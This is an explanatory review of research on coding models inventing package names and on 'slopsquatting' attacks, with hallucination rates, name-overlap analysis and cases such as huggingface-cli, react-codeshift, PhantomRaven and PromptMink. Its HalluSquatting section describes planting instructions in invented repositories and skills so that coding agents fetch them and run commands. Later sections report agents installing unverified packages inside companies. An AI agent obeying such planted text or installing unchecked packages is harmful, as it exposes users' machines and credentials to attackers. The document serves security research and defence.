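Churilov sent the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026, each model answered almost 40,000 prompts once, for a total of 199,840 answers. Churilov collected package names from the install commands and import statements. In November 2026, he checked the suspicious ones against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

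The table shows the results in per cent. The mention-level rate is the share of package references that are hallucinated, and the generation-level rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one hallucinated package. The last column gives the generation-level rate with refusals excluded.

| Model | Mention level | Python only | JavaScript only | Generation level | Refusals | Generation level without refusals |
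|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 3.1 |

The differences at the mention level are small, and those between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant. The two Claude models have significantly lower rates than these three. Haiku, the smaller Claude model, has a lower rate than Sonnet, although larger models usually invent fewer names. Churilov has no explanation for this exception.

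These numbers come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave higher rates that still circulate. An October conference abstract from OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for the security of open-source software, gives a range of 4.62% to 6.10%.

The corrections removed 1,592 of the 7,955 hallucinated references that the earlier versions had counted across the five models, which is about a fifth:

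- 906 were import names of real packages, so the code was correct.
- 305 were names that the registries would reject.
- 299 belonged to packages that already existed when the model answered. The earlier versions had used package lists from 2025, which did not include them.
- 75 were cases that Churilov could not settle, and 7 had other reasons, such as a different spelling of an existing name.

The rates therefore fell because Churilov applied the definition more carefully to the same answers, not because the models improved. Import names accounted for more than half of the reduction.

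### Why the worst model can also look like the best

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate at the mention level and the lowest at the generation level. The two rates have different denominators:

mention-level rate = hallucinated package references ÷ all package references

generation-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated package ÷ all answers

GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated 982 of its roughly 19,600 package references, a mention-level rate of 5.02%. These appeared in about 860 of its 39,969 answers, a generation-level rate of 2.15%. But it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Refusals lower the generation-level rate because they count as answers but contain no code, and therefore no invented packages. They don't affect the mention-level rate because they add no references. Without refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's generation-level rate is 2.15 ÷ 0.6849, or 3.1%, which moves it from the lowest rate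 to the third lowest.

It does not rank last, because its answers mention fewer packages, about 0.7 per answered prompt compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's references are slightly more reliable, but it makes more of them per answer and so has more chances to make a mistake.

Churilov counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, including an empty reply or the word "none". Some Stack Overflow questions don't call for code, so some of these replies may have been reasonable. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. Its result is therefore the least certain of the five.

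The generation-level rate without refusals is the most useful figure for a developer who wants to know how often an answer will contain an invented package. Only the mention-level rate can be compared with the 2024 study.

### Have models improved since 2024?

Measured per mention, the five newer models hallucinate packages about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024. Churilov compares Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, the lowest rate in the earlier study. The GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python, but adding its JavaScript results gives 3.76%, still very close to Haiku's rate.

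All five newer models hallucinated packages more often than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (where its rate was 3.59%) and less often in JavaScript (4.00%). In 2024 the models' average rate was higher in JavaScript, but now every model has a higher rate in Python.

Some of this reversal may come from how the researchers collected names. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, while Churilov read the names from code. Krishna and colleagues also read names from code, and the 2024 models they tested already had a lower average hallucination rate in JavaScript (14.7%) than in Python (23.1%). The list Churilov used to recognise correct Python imports also covers only about 1,157 names, so some correct imports probably still count as hallucinated. This is much less of a problem in JavaScript because code normally imports a package under the name used to install it.

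The clearest change is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, has a rate of 4.80%, close to Gemini's, whereas the open models of 2024 averaged 21.7%. But DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than those models, so its rate is not evidence that small open models have caught up. Which model Churilov tested is also not entirely certain, because DeepSeek's service does not let users fix a version, and some responses during the test identified the model as V4 Flash.

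The prompts may also have become easier for newer models. Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025, so the models Churilov tested may have been trained on them, which would lower the measured rates. Churilov did not write new prompts to check. Churilov's method also missed some ways of naming packages, including requirements files and install commands for package managers such as uv and yarn, so it may have missed some hallucinations.

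The results also leave out the models that developers are most likely to use now, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and anything that OpenAI and Google have released since March 2026. Even from early 2026, the sample included no Opus model and only a small version of GPT-5.4. The long-term trend suggests that larger models invent fewer names, but Haiku invented fewer than Sonnet, so the trend may not hold for any particular model.

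### How the request changes the rate

A developer can cause a hallucination by asking for a library that does not exist, perhaps after misremembering a name or copying it from an unreliable source. Krishna and colleagues found that such requests nearly doubled the hallucination rate, but they tested only a few.

Djire and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 1,000 requests per language that told a model to install and use a non-existent package. Mistral 7B, the most reliable of their eight models, invented 8% to 25% of packages in ordinary requests, depending on the language, and 47% to 77% in the misleading ones. The rate was lower with misleading requests in only one of the 32 combinations of model and language.

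The user supplied the false name in this test, so these percentages measure how often a model goes along with the mistake instead of correcting it, not how often it invents a package name on its own. The models were also small, and larger ones may be better at noticing the mistake. An attacker can exploit a false name whether the user or the model wrote it first, as long as somebody installs the package.

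Krishna and colleagues advise developers to name the package they want, because models are much more likely to use a package that the request mentions. This is good advice if the developer has checked the name.

Requests for recommendations seem riskier than requests for code. Li and Gao tested four GPT and Llama models with questions based on Stack Overflow posts, and the models invented considerably more third-party components when the prompt explicitly asked them to recommend some. A request for recommendations pushes a model to produce names, whereas it can answer a request for code with a very common package or none at all.

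Longer lists of packages tended to contain a larger share of invented names in data from Djire and colleagues. They calculated the hallucination rate both across all the packages a model listed and as an average of the rates for individual prompts. The first method gives more weight to prompts that produced long lists, and it usually gave a higher rate. The largest gap was for Qwen 1.5B in Rust, at 63% by the first method and 40% by the second. Models may invent names when they run out of real packages to suggest, but difficult requests may also lead to both longer lists and more mistakes.

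Hallucination rates also depend on the subject of the request. In the 2024 study, all 16 models had higher rates in Python when a prompt concerned a question or package that had been popular in 2023 than when it concerned older material. Churilov found the same pattern in models trained long after 2023, which hallucinated 3.10% of references on the 2023 set of Stack Overflow questions and 2.28% on the older set. Early training cutoffs therefore probably don't fully explain the difference. Newer topics may be harder because less has been written about them, even when a model's training data is recent enough to include them.

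Churilov's models also had a higher hallucination rate on the tasks written by Llama 2 (about 5%) than on the Stack Overflow questions (2% to 3%). In 2024, nearly all the models showed the opposite pattern. Churilov suggests this is because the artificial tasks are less like the models' training data. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the Stack Overflow questions and their answers. If so, the rate for unfamiliar questions from real developers would be higher than the Stack Overflow rate.

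### Agents that can check

In nearly all of these tests, a model answered from memory, but a coding agent can read the manifest, search the registry or try to install a package. If the installation fails because the name is unregistered, the agent can look for a real package, and the finished program may contain no sign of the mistake.

Agents are harder to study because they can replace a hallucinated name after the install fails. That install would have succeeded if an attacker had registered the name, so researchers measuring the security risk need to count every name an agent tries to install, including those it later replaces. A count based on finished manifests will be too low.

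*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, contains the best-known comparison of models and agents. Park used a model to write 100 Python web application tasks, most of which called for several very new libraries. Park first gave all 100 tasks to models without agent tools, then chose the ten that produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

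Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models had. Cursor invented the fewest. Park had connected it to three additional tools, for looking up documentation, planning in steps and searching the web. The report describes this setup as checking each package against a live index, but none of the three tools looks up packages directly in PyPI.

The experiment is too weak to establish that agents halve the rate. Park selected the tasks on which the models had done worst, and some of those results were probably bad luck, so the same models might have done better on a second attempt even without tools. Ten tasks is also a very small sample, and the agents may not have run the same models as the first part of the test, since Cursor chose its model automatically.

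Some of the tasks were also misleading. In three of the five examples that Park prints, every missing package was a library that the task had told the agent to use. Those failures show that agents can follow a false instruction, but not that they invented the names. Park also derived package names from import statements, which can differ from the package names, so the count may include correct code. The absolute numbers are therefore unreliable, but they show that access to tools did not prevent every mistake.

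Newer research supports the idea that actually looking things up matters more than being able to. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested whether Cursor's command-line agent could find the right GitHub repositories. The agent was correct 93.4% of the time when it searched first, but hallucinated 99.1% of the time when it did not. These percentages cannot be used as rates of invented packages, because a repository's address includes the owner's name, which makes it harder to guess than a package name.

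The stale-version tests by Sharma and colleagues used much newer agents and provide limited evidence about invented names. In the 360 runs without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declared the expected, real package 285 times. One other run timed out, and the rest declared no dependency. But every task concerned one of the most downloaded packages in its ecosystem, where a model is least likely to invent a name, and the researchers did not report whether the agents had tried other names first.

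How an agent adds packages probably determines how close its hallucination rate is to that of a model without tools. An install command checks the registry, so an unregistered name causes an immediate error. An agent that writes names into a file from memory, as both agents did for GitHub Actions, has no more protection than a model without tools until something tries to install them.

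## Why different models invent the same names

To exploit an invented package name, an attacker has to predict it and register it before somebody tries to install it. The hallucination rate alone doesn't determine how easy the names are to predict. Suppose two models each invent a package in 300 of 10,000 answers, a rate of 3%. If the first model never uses the same name twice, an attacker gains nothing by registering one of its old names, because the model won't recommend it again. If the second model gives the same name in 30 of those answers, an attacker who registers it can expect the model to recommend it about 30 times in the next 10,000.

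A name can recur because one model repeats it or because several models each invent it. *Phantom Squatting*, a study of web addresses invented by models, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, treats these as two separate signs that an attacker could predict an address. When models from different companies invent the same name, an attacker can register it once and put the users of all those models at risk, rather than the users of only one.

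### Repetition within one model

The usually quoted figure for repetition, 43%, comes from Spracklen and colleagues. They randomly sampled 500 prompts that had already produced an invented Python package and sent each one to the model ten more times. They used four models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama 7B. The original invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the remaining 18%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases.

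The 43% therefore describes names that a model had already invented once in response to exactly the same prompt. The sample also over-represents persistent names, because the more often a prompt produces a name, the more likely that name was to appear in the original run. This is reasonable for estimating what developers encounter, since they also see persistent names more often. A name that "never came back" could still return, because a name with a one-in-20 chance of appearing in each answer has a 60% chance of being absent from ten answers in a row.

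An earlier and much smaller test found less repetition. SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Bar Lanyado repeated 20 questions that had produced invented packages and found repetition rates of around 15%. The highest was 24.2%, for Cohere's model. The two results are hard to compare because the tests used different models and numbers of repeats.

Two developers rarely type exactly the same prompt, so repetition across different prompts matters more in practice. Because Churilov sent each prompt to each model only once, any name a model repeated in separate answers came from different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages in about 935 answers but used only 605 different names, so some names must have recurred across prompts.

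In many cases, a persistent invented name is probably the model's most likely answer. Random word choice doesn't explain these names, because the hallucination rate rose slightly when Spracklen and colleagues used settings that stop a model from picking unlikely words.

### Names that several models share

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because the sample included several models from the same families, such as four versions of CodeLlama, which presumably shared much of their training data. Real packages were spread far more evenly across the models.

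The 81% figure counts each distinct name once, however often it appeared, so rare names dominate it. The 440,445 invented references contained 205,474 distinct names, or about two references per name. A small group of shared names could account for many of the references and barely affect the percentage.

Churilov's newer data contain such a group. All five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127, and *幽靈依賴*, a Chinese-language news article (张, 2026), still gives that number. Exactly four of the five models invented another 128 names. The 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented references (2,699 of 6,363). The models used each of them 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other names. Part of this gap results from how the group is defined,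 because a name that all five models invented must have at least five references.

| Type of name | PyPI names | npm names | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit away from a registered package | 49 | 5 | 1,571 |
| In an npm scope that an organisation owns | 0 | 4 | 148 |
| Other | 39 | 7 | 980 |
| All | 88 | 16 | 2,699 |

Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit (one character added, deleted or replaced) away from a registered package. This may not mean that models misspell real names, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many plausible names are close to a registered one by chance. Churilov considers matches within two edits, which 81 of the 104 names have, too common to be informative. The same objection applies, less strongly, to matches within one edit. Churilov did not measure how often a made-up but plausible name would come that close by accident.

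### Measuring the overlap

Jaccard overlap measures how similar two lists are:

J = names on both lists ÷ names on at least one of the lists

The Jaccard index (J) is 0 if two lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different names, of which 344 appeared on both lists, so J = 344 ÷ 1,005 = 0.342. This was the highest overlap among the ten pairs of models. The average was 0.219 and the lowest was 0.173.

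These Jaccard values are lower than the share of each model's invented names that the other model also invents, because the denominator counts the unshared names from both lists. If the two lists are equally long, that share is 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. An overlap of 0.219 then means a share of 36%, and 0.342 means 51%.

Models from the same company do not necessarily make the same mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of only 0.176, the second lowest of the ten pairs. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, seem to have found the opposite with two Llama models. They took 85 Python prompts on which the smaller model had repeatedly named suspicious packages and gave them to the larger model, which also failed on 71. The two models often gave the same invented names, but many of the prompts were traps, and some of these contained a made-up package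 name, so a shared name may have come from the prompt. The researchers also counted some registered packages as invented because their registry entries looked suspicious, so not all 71 failures involved a non-existent package.

### How a wrong name could arise

The cause of package hallucinations is still an open question, as Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge. Deleted packages and names from other programming languages account for only a minority of cases. The explanations below are mostly conjecture and can overlap.

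A model might merge two real names. 张 gives the example of react-codeshift, a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two tools for rewriting code. A security researcher has since registered the blended name. According to 张, 38% of invented names are such blends, 13% are near-misspellings and 51% are pure inventions. Aikido, a security company, gives the same percentages for misspellings and inventions.

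This breakdown probably comes from a misreading of the 2024 study. Spracklen and colleagues counted the edits between each invented Python name and the nearest real one. They found one or two edits for 13.4% of names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%. Those groups closely match the quoted percentages, but the number of edits doesn't show whether a name is a blend. For example, react-codeshift blends react-codemod and jscodeshift. It is five edits from the first and six from the second, so it would fall in the middle group or the last depending on which parent it was compared with. Blends do occur, but the 38% doesn't measure how common they are.

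A model might also extend a naming convention too far. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the real package @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http alongside @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger, which does not exist. The invented name seems to follow the pattern of the real one, with the type of data first and its destination second. Python has more varied naming styles than npm, and Churilov suggests this gives models more ways to build a plausible but wrong name.

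A guessed package name is also less likely to count as an invention when the registry is larger. Krishna and colleagues point out that npm has far more packages than PyPI or Rust's crates.io, so an arbitrary name is more likely to exist there. They suggest this may explain JavaScript's lower hallucination rate in their test, but three registries were too few to establish it.

The explanation with the most evidence is that models confuse a package's name with the name of the module that programs import from it. These names can differ, as with the package Pillow, which is imported as PIL. If no package is registered under the module's name, an install command that uses it refers to a package that doesn't exist.

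In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) came closest to testing whether this kind of confusion makes models agree. They had six models write Rust code for 2,794 tasks and checked the names of the crates (Rust's packages). In about 45% of the cases they counted as hallucinations, the model had treated a module as a separate crate. The average Jaccard overlap between two models was 0.44 for these module names and 0.16 for the other hallucinated names. Models were therefore much more likely to agree on a wrong crate name when it was the name of a real module.

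The measurement has problems, though. Many of the modules belong to Rust's standard library, so most researchers would not count them as invented packages. Five of the ten most frequent "crates" are the names of ordinary Rust types with the same stray letter in front. This looks like an error in the researchers' software. Such an error would affect every model's output and could inflate the overlap.

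Churilov removed 54 Python names from his data because they were import names of real packages. All five models had produced 26 of those 54, compared with only 88 of the 1,746 PyPI names that remained. Models seem to agree on module names because these names are real and appear in a lot of code.

Some of the 104 shared names may also be correct import names. Four of them begin with @ember, like @ember/service, and refer to modules in the Ember web framework's main package, which Ember programs can import without installing anything extra. Churilov excluded correct import names only for Python, so some of the 148 references to these four names may be correct code. He expects the correct Python imports that his list missed to be mostly names that few models produce.

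Models may also learn the same errors from the same public text. If several popular tutorials call a package by an informal name, every company that trains on those tutorials gives its model the same wrong example. Churilov proposes both this and overextended naming conventions as reasons why the same names recur across companies. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) speculates that some apparently invented names could be the real names of companies' private packages, which models learned from leaked code.

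Learned errors are hard to distinguish from overextended conventions by looking at a model's output. Both models in Unit 42's study were released before attackers registered the web addresses the models produced, so Unit 42 argues that the addresses came from the models' language patterns. This timing rules out learning from the attackers' own sites, but an older document could have contained the same wrong address. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to add a wrong package name to a model's training data and check whether the model repeats it.

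### Why overlap is not evidence of copying

The overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini may be high because one company trained its model on the other's output, because both models trained on the same public web pages, or because they build names from descriptions in similar ways. All five models also answered the same prompts, and a prompt that describes a package's function already suggests a name for it. Churilov writes that his data cannot distinguish shared training data from similar naming patterns, and he draws no conclusion about whether either company used the other's data.

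The two Claude models come from one company and probably share a lot of training data, yet their overlap is about half that of DeepSeek and GPT. This suggests that a high overlap is poor evidence that two models are related. Jaccard overlap is also symmetrical, so it could not show who copied from whom even if copying had occurred.

### Shared inventions and shared defaults

Different models can recommend the same real package, such as fpdf2 for PDF invoices, just as they can invent the same package name. In both cases, one package can affect users of different models, and switching models may not help.

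An attacker who wants to reach fpdf2's users has to get past its maintainers, but an invented name may not have an owner, and if it doesn't, the first person to register it controls what everyone who installs it gets.

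## Slopsquatting and the evidence of its use

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name because language models tend to invent it, then waits for a model to recommend it. Researchers have published harmless packages under such names and shown that people and agents install them, and security companies have found malicious packages whose names a model might have invented. It is much less certain that attackers have used the method on a large scale.

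### How it differs from older attacks

Typosquatting relies on people mistyping the name of a real package. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's article for the security company Aikido, gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published in 2017 to catch people looking for the popular package cross-env.

In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. Package managers that search both the public and private registries often install whichever package has the higher version number, so attackers tend to choose very high ones. Alex Birsan publicized the method in 2021 after using it to run harmless code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. Attackers still use it. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes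 a campaign that collected information about developers' machines, apparently to prepare for later attacks.

Unlike typosquatting and dependency confusion, slopsquatting needs neither a typing mistake nor a private package, but all three attacks leave a malicious package with a plausible name in the registry. A case counts as slopsquatting if the attacker chose the name because models invent it, which is rarely clear from the package itself. About half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one edit away from the name of a registered package, so an attacker who was counting on human typing mistakes might also catch the models' users.

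### From a warning to a word

The security researcher Bar Lanyado warned in 2023 that attackers could register the package names that chatbots invent. Lanyado followed up in 2024 with a test on PyPI and a larger study for Lasso Security that put 47,803 how-to questions to four models.

The attack got its name in April 2025. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, suggested "slopsquatting" in a conversation about non-existent packages that people try to install. The word combines "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting". The other developer in the conversation posted it on Mastodon, and it caught on quickly. The security company Socket published an article about slopsquatting on 8 April, and Park had used the word as the title of the Trend Micro report by June.

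The idea has since spread beyond packages, for example to the invented web addresses that Unit 42 studied.

### What an attacker needs

Slopsquatting harms someone only if a model gives a package name, the registry lets an outsider register that name, an attacker owns it, and a person or agent installs the malicious package while it is still available.

Many invented names cannot be registered. Churilov sent an early version of the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket in April 2026. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names could be registered. PyPI's team found that 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names could be registered under its rules and list of prohibited names. That is still enough for an attack, because an attacker needs only one name that models recommend often.

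Nor does installation always lead to harm. The package's code has to run, and it has to find something worth stealing or damaging.

### Lanyado's empty package

In early 2024 Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and its real command-line tool comes with a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado registered the name huggingface-cli on PyPI and uploaded an empty package. According to Durnas, it received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

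Although the package's owner was not hostile, the test showed every other part of an attack: a model can recommend an unregistered name, an outsider can register it, and many people will then install the package.

It did not show how many of the 30,000 downloads resulted from a model's suggestion. Some people probably followed Alibaba's instructions. Others could have guessed the name, because huggingface-cli was also the command for running the real tool. A less natural name would probably have attracted far fewer downloads.

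### An invented name in 237 repositories

Nearly two years later, the invented name react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names, spread without anyone planning it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces its first appearance to 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written agent skills to a public GitHub repository, apparently without checking them. An agent skill is a text file of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of job. At least two of the skills contained instructions to run react-codeshift through npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step.

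Other people copied the files. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories referred to it. About 100 of these were forks (copies of the whole original repository) with the file still in its original place. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

Eriksen's package was empty. It received about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. Aikido's other test packages of this kind typically got 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and from services that copy the whole registry, and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. This inference is reasonable, but download counts do not identify who or what downloaded the package, and some of the 12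 later downloads may have come from people or late scanners.

A model probably invented the name only once or a few times, and the name then spread through copying. Tests of how often a model repeats an invented name would miss this danger, because an agent can read the name in a skill file without inventing it. But the case also shows that a widely copied name can attract little traffic. Eriksen concluded that "Nobody got pwned", meaning that nobody was hacked.

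### unused-imports and its disputed publisher

The best-known malicious package that security companies link to slopsquatting is unused-imports. The genuine package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* (2025) lists unused-imports among 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. The packages looked harmless in the registry, but installing one made npm download and run more code from the publisher's server.

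Koi Security argues that the publisher chose names that AI assistants invent, and that some victims installed the packages on an assistant's advice. It gives no example of a model recommending any of them. Human error explains unused-imports just as well, because ESLint's configuration files let developers leave out the prefix "eslint-plugin-", and a person could easily mistake the short form for the package's name.

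In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages that the same publisher released between November 2025 and February 2026. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say one large group of names relied on developers forgetting a prefix. Other names imitated a company's private packages, which is closer to dependency confusion. The publisher seems to have tried many kinds of plausible names, some of which models may also invent.

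It is unclear whether the publisher was an attacker. In March 2026 the publisher contacted Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, denied any malicious intent, and said the purpose was to prove to companies that they were vulnerable and perhaps to collect rewards for reporting it. Koi Security had written that the packages were stealing access credentials, but Misal and Raj concluded that no credentials appeared to have left the affected machines. The code did collect email addresses, network details and information about the systems that build and test software.

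Misal and Raj still had good reasons to classify the packages as malware. The code collected far more data than a demonstration needed, and the publisher kept changing account names and didn't tell users they were part of an experiment. After Misal and Raj's article appeared, the publisher replaced the data-collecting code on one server, but new packages that seem to come from the same source were still appearing on npm in late April.

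Durnas presents unused-imports as a possible case of slopsquatting but concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the publisher intended with the name. npm has since taken control of the name, so nobody else can publish under it.

### Why downloads are not victims

Reports on both cases have exaggerated the numbers. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) counted the 86,000 downloads as 86,000 "potential victims". 張 wrote that 237 repositories had automatically downloaded react-codeshift, but they only contained its name.

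A download is one transfer of a file from the registry, and scanners and copying services download nearly every new package. If each of Koi Security's 126 packages received the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen considers normal, those alone would add up to 7,600 to 12,600, or 9% to 15% of the total. New versions may set off another round of downloads, and automated systems may also install the same package repeatedly.

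Download counts can also understate the number of victims. Many companies keep a local copy of each package they use, so one download from npm may supply hundreds of machines. According to Durnas, unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, but those could have come from a few badly configured build systems or many separate developers.

Some researchers count the machines that contact their server after installing a test package. These counts are better evidence that the code ran, but they still need careful filtering because security companies run suspicious packages on isolated machines to see what the packages do.

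### What happened to 2,282 invented names

The studies of single packages started with names that had already attracted attention. Churilov instead tracked all 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April 2026. By the November check, about six months later, 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. Among the unpublished names that were registered, the median time to registration was 89 days.

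An accident let the study also examine whether publishing invented names helps attackers. Churilov reported the names that all five models had invented to PyPI and Socket on 29 April, and the next day uploaded the list to a public repository by mistake, where it stayed public until 7 November. Churilov wrote an analysis plan before checking the registries, and compared the published names with names that exactly four models had invented.

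After matching the names by length and frequency, Churilov found that none of 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Publication therefore had no detectable effect on registration, and an increase of more than 2.5 points is unlikely.

This does not prove that publication is safe. Churilov calculates that a comparison of groups this size would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen it. Attackers who knew about it might also have been waiting for a better moment.

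The 25 registrations are hard to interpret, because Churilov mostly used information from the registries and did not inspect the packages:

- One contained malware, and npm removed it.
- One was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reserved name.
- One, the only registration from the published list, was also empty.
- The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not examine.

The number of malicious packages therefore lies between one and 23. Many of the 22 may be ordinary projects, because models invent plausible names that a developer could also have chosen independently. To find out whether a name is more likely to be registered because a model invented it, a study would have to compare invented names with equally plausible ones that no model had produced. It is also unclear whether the publisher of the confirmed malware got the name from a model.

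Churilov also found that the models suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had once contained malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced them with harmless placeholders, so an attacker cannot simply register those names again. The other ten had disappeared from PyPI.

These names show that models can recommend a package long after a registry has removed it for being malicious. They are weaker evidence of slopsquatting, because earlier attackers may have chosen them as likely typing mistakes, and models may have learned the same mistakes from people's code. A model may also have learned a name from the malicious package itself.

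### Invented repositories and skills

Models also invent the addresses of code repositories and the names of agent skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* calls exploiting these errors "HalluSquatting", and Kovacs (2026) reported on it in July in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*. The danger is greatest when a user gives only a project's name, because the model then has to supply the owner's name for the GitHub address. The models got the owner wrong for 92% of recently popular repositories.

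The researchers registered some invented names, placed instructions for agents there, and tested whether an agent would fetch them and run a command they contained. Six coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, did so in 20% to 65% of trials. Three general-purpose assistants did so in 40% to 100% of trials with invented skills. Each combination of tool and model had only 10 or 20 trials, so the individual percentages are rough.

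These tests covered every step from the model's mistake to a command running on the machine. However, the researchers were the only owners. They also deliberately chose requests that models handle badly, so the high rates do not carry over to ordinary package installs. The results suggest that an agent often fails to notice when it has fetched the wrong material.

### Unclaimed names in documentation

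An agent can also find an unregistered name in a company's own documentation. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes their contents for language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) summarises a study by an Israeli start-up that looked for such files on 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. Of 8,265 files, 120 (1.5%) referred to at least one unregistered package or web address.

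The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. The first response came within an hour. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that it came from a Fortune 500 company and that a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This is stronger evidence that agents install unfamiliar packages inside real companies than a download count would be. But models probably invented only some of the names. TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes, and renamed or abandoned packages as sources. The study is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, but it matters for defence because the agent's behaviour is equally risky wherever the name came from.

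Most llms.txt files are never read, according to Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*, which examined server records and live traffic. But large companies' documentation probably gets more visits from agents than the average site in that sample. An attacker would also need only a few readers if the readers' machines had valuable access.

### PromptMink

Attackers can also publish a package that a model might choose on its merits, without relying on invented names. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes such a campaign, which the company named PromptMink. Over seven months, attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Pezo attributes the packages to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

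The packages formed two layers. The outer packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malware, but they depended on inner packages that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. When npm removed an inner package, the attackers replaced it and kept the outer package, along with whatever reputation it had gained.

Pezo found an outer package in a cryptocurrency trading program. A commit on 28 February 2026 that listed Claude Opus as co-author had added it, which also brought in the malicious package as a transitive dependency. In another case, an AI agent posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed.

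Pezo suspects, based on the number of packages and the boastful descriptions of how well they worked, that the attackers wrote the documentation to attract coding agents. The two cases are consistent with this but do not prove it. A co-author credit shows that Claude helped with the commit, but Claude may not have selected the package. Boastful documentation may also be aimed at people. Rizzo found in *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network* that the wider campaign also promoted malicious packages on social media and placed them in more than 100 GitHub repositories, where human developers would see them.

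PromptMink is not slopsquatting, because the attackers' packages already existed when a model recommended them. Checking that a package exists would therefore not have stopped it. PromptMink is closer to an attack on agents' default choices.

### The search for a large campaign

The largest malicious campaign labeled slopsquatting reached npm in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788 packages, most of which appeared within 48 hours. The packages installed software that gave the attackers control of Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package, without needing an install script.

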